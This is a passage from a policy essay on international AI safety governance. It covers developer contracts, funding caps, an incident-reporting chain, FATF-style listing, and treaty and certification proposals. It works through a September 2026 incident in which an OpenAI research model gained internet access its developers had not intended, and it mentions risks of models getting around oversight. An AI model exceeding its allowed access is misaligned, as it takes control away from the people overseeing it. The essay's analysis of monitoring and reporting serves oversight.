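The body would need to offer companies something in return, as WHO offers vaccine makers virus samples. It could give signatories confidential warnings about weaknesses found in other companies' models, or run a single set of tests that many governments accept in place of their own. The tests would probably appeal more to developers, because a company selling in 50 countries would rather not be tested separately in each.

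Companies have started to accept outside examiners voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes the company's first arrangement with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors work on site, under protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. This suggests that a company can let outsiders in without losing its secrets. But the pilot is voluntary and may not continue. A contract with an international body should therefore run for several years and let an arbitrator decide disputes.

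Contracts have the same selection problem as the tobacco treaty. The most careful developers will sign first, and the developer most likely to hide an incident may never sign. A contract might also give its signatories a reputation for safety that the body cannot check.

### Funding that survives a departure

An AI safety body could limit the damage from losing a major funder, as WHO did when the United States left, by capping each contributor's share of its budget. Suppose it needs $50 million a year, caps each contributor at 10%, and keeps a reserve equal to one year's spending. If its two largest contributors left together, it would lose at most $10 million a year, and the reserve could cover the gap for at least five years.

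The limit would force the body to turn down money at the start. If one government offered $20 million, the body could accept only $5 million and would need at least nine other contributors to reach its budget. Contracted companies could supply some of the rest through fees, as vaccine makers do for WHO's influenza network. Because those companies would be paying their own monitor, a fixed formula should set the fee, and a company that objects to a finding should not be able to negotiate a lower one.

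Budget rules cannot replace a member's cooperation. Even if the body could pay its staff for five years after the United States left, it would immediately lose the American government's reports.

### Following one incident through the chain

On 20 September 2026 a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access that its developers had not intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October. Condon's report for the Associated Press dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents. Both could be right if the company stopped some work at once and the rest later. A dated notice to an independent body would have shown when the pause began.

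OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm about the event within 15 minutes, and reviewers at the company received it three minutes later. Unlike the detection of a disease outbreak, this did not depend on a patient reaching a clinic or a sample travelling to a laboratory. The table shows what would have followed under the rules proposed above.

| Step | Who acts | Latest date | Likely obstacle |
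|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | OpenAI tells the US authority | 21 September | No law clearly required it |
| Forwarding | The US authority tells the international body | 22 September | The United States might not be a member |
| Questions | The body asks the US authority for details and gets an answer | 23 September | The body has only the company's account to go on |
| Warning | The body alerts other governments and developers | 23 September | Details could reveal how capable the model was |
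| Publication | The body publishes if the US authority has not replied | 25 September | The US government may object |

The first obstacle is the gap in the law. Nobody was hurt, so California's three harm-based categories did not apply, and the fourth would have required evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. The model was also still in research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's assessment process for Californian and European law mainly to released models, but also to some internal ones where the risk is that a model gets around oversight, so a lawyer could argue this case either way.

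If the existing deadlines had applied, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 September and the European code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 September. California's 15 days would have ended on 5 October, four days after the pause ended.

The chain would probably have stalled at the second step even with a better law. That week, President Trump agreed with China's President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A government can want warnings about other countries' models without wanting to hand over reports about its own companies. A contract with OpenAI would have given the body another way to get the information.

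Verification would have been difficult too. The body could have requested records from the outside service that the model reached and compared them with OpenAI's account, but it could not have demanded OpenAI's internal logs. A domestic authority has more power. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over its security. An international body would need a member government to use such powers and share the results.

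The body would have added a modest benefit in this case. OpenAI voluntarily published an account on 25 September, so the public would not have learned about the event much sooner. Other developers could have received a confidential warning about two days earlier and checked their own systems. The event would have been a notice, the lowest level on the scale above, because the company judged it less severe than earlier incidents. This case involved good monitoring and a company willing to talk. The chain would be more useful with a developer that preferred to say nothing, but an employee or a researcher would then have to start it.

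The body would not have helped contain the model. OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and no international procedure will be that fast. The purpose of reports is to help others who might have the same problem.

### How a public list can lead to penalties

Ignoring a body that cannot impose penalties can still have consequences if banks, customers or governments act on what it publishes. The best example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 and which has about 40 members. Its standards against money laundering and terrorist financing do not legally bind states. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and practice. Three times a year, FATF updates two public lists: a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them, and a "black list" of the worst cases, such as Iran and North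 Korea.

Banks put most of the pressure on countries on FATF's grey list; FATF itself does not fine them. Banks have to check customers in risky countries more carefully, and the extra checks cost money, so some banks charge more or stop doing business there. This gives a listed government a reason to change its laws, apart from any legal duty.

The political scientist Julia Morse tested this in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that listing significantly increased the number of countries that criminalized terrorist financing, and that pressure from banks was an important reason.

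Studies disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country's economy. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that foreign capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when FATF put a country on the grey list. In a 2016 study of international payments for the Center for Global Development, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that the number of payments a listed country received fell by up to 10%, but the number it sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. FATF lists countries that already have weak institutions, so some of the lost investment might have gone elsewhere anyway.

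It is unclear whether the new laws have stopped much crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the money laundered worldwide. In the terms used for WHO, the lists have improved implementation, but their effectiveness against laundering is much harder to show.

The lists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and of companies that transfer migrants' wages, because checking these customers costs more than the banks earn from them. Some governments have used anti-money-laundering rules as an excuse to restrict organisations that criticise them. FATF began studying these side effects in 2021.

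For AI, the equivalent would be a public list of developers that do not report incidents or answer questions. As with FATF, the body would only publish the list, and others would decide how to respond. Governments could refuse to buy from the listed developers, insurers could charge them more, and large customers could ask them why they were listed. Macron's idea of requiring companies to accept the Paris principles before they enter a market would work similarly.

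However, FATF has been hardest on countries that need access to foreign banks more than those banks need them. Its 2016 review of the United States found serious gaps in the rules on disclosing who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on the grey list. A body that listed AI developers would also be tempted to spare the powerful ones. Businesses also can't easily stop using a leading model if the alternatives are worse. And if a list led customers to drop any developer that reported an incident, it would discourage honest reporting. The body should therefore list developers for failing to report or reply, and never for the number of incidents they disclose.

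### Certification, four institutions or a treaty

Some published designs go further than a reporting body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, based partly on FATF, that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would supervise developers, and the organisation would check that each country's rules met a minimum standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips.

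An optional rule would require a country to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Suppose ten countries join. Without the rule, each would prefer to keep trading while the other nine bear the cost of a ban. The rule discourages this because a country that quietly drops the ban risks losing access to nine markets. Trager and colleagues point out that states would then have to act together to *avoid* enforcing the agreement.

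This works best against a small country. If the United States stayed out, other members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which could include a large share of their imports. Those goods would be very hard to trace, and few governments would want to try. The United States and its allies also hold much of the leverage over chips. The design could still work if the large powers joined, and it respects their secrecy better than inspection would, since foreign officials need not enter a laboratory. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, but WHO's members took six years to agree a voluntary code on recruiting nurses and doctors.

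*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible institutions. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another was Duncan Snidal, whose theory of hard and soft law helps to explain WHO's codes.

| Institution | Main job | Existing model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on risks and benefits | The UN climate panel | Politics, and a shortage of research |
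| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | FATF and the nuclear and civil aviation agencies | Persuading states to join and keeping standards current |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine partnership | The same systems can do harm |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN, the physics laboratory | Getting access to models without draining companies of safety staff |

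Keeping these jobs apart is sensible, because a commission that needs governments to approve its science should not also have to accuse one of them of hiding an incident. But the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list for international institutions do not include receiving incident reports. The closest is monitoring compliance, though a company can follow every standard and still have an accident. WHO's experience suggests adding an alarm service as a separate function, possibly within the governance organisation.

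The strictest of these proposals is a treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier plans and proposed rigorous oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Two of the three authors belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to humanity's survival.

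In the September 2026 case, only this treaty would have given outsiders a say in whether and when OpenAI resumed training. It would also require much more agreement than governments have shown so far, starting with how much computing should trigger oversight. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Any threshold would need regular revision, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

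The institutes would also have to decide when a risk was unacceptable, which can't yet be settled by tests alone. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof, in which one side wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, and the other wants developers to show that it is safe. Because the tests are so uncertain, that choice could decide most cases. Regulators will rarely be able to order a pause if they must prove danger, but few frontier models could go ahead if companies must prove safety.
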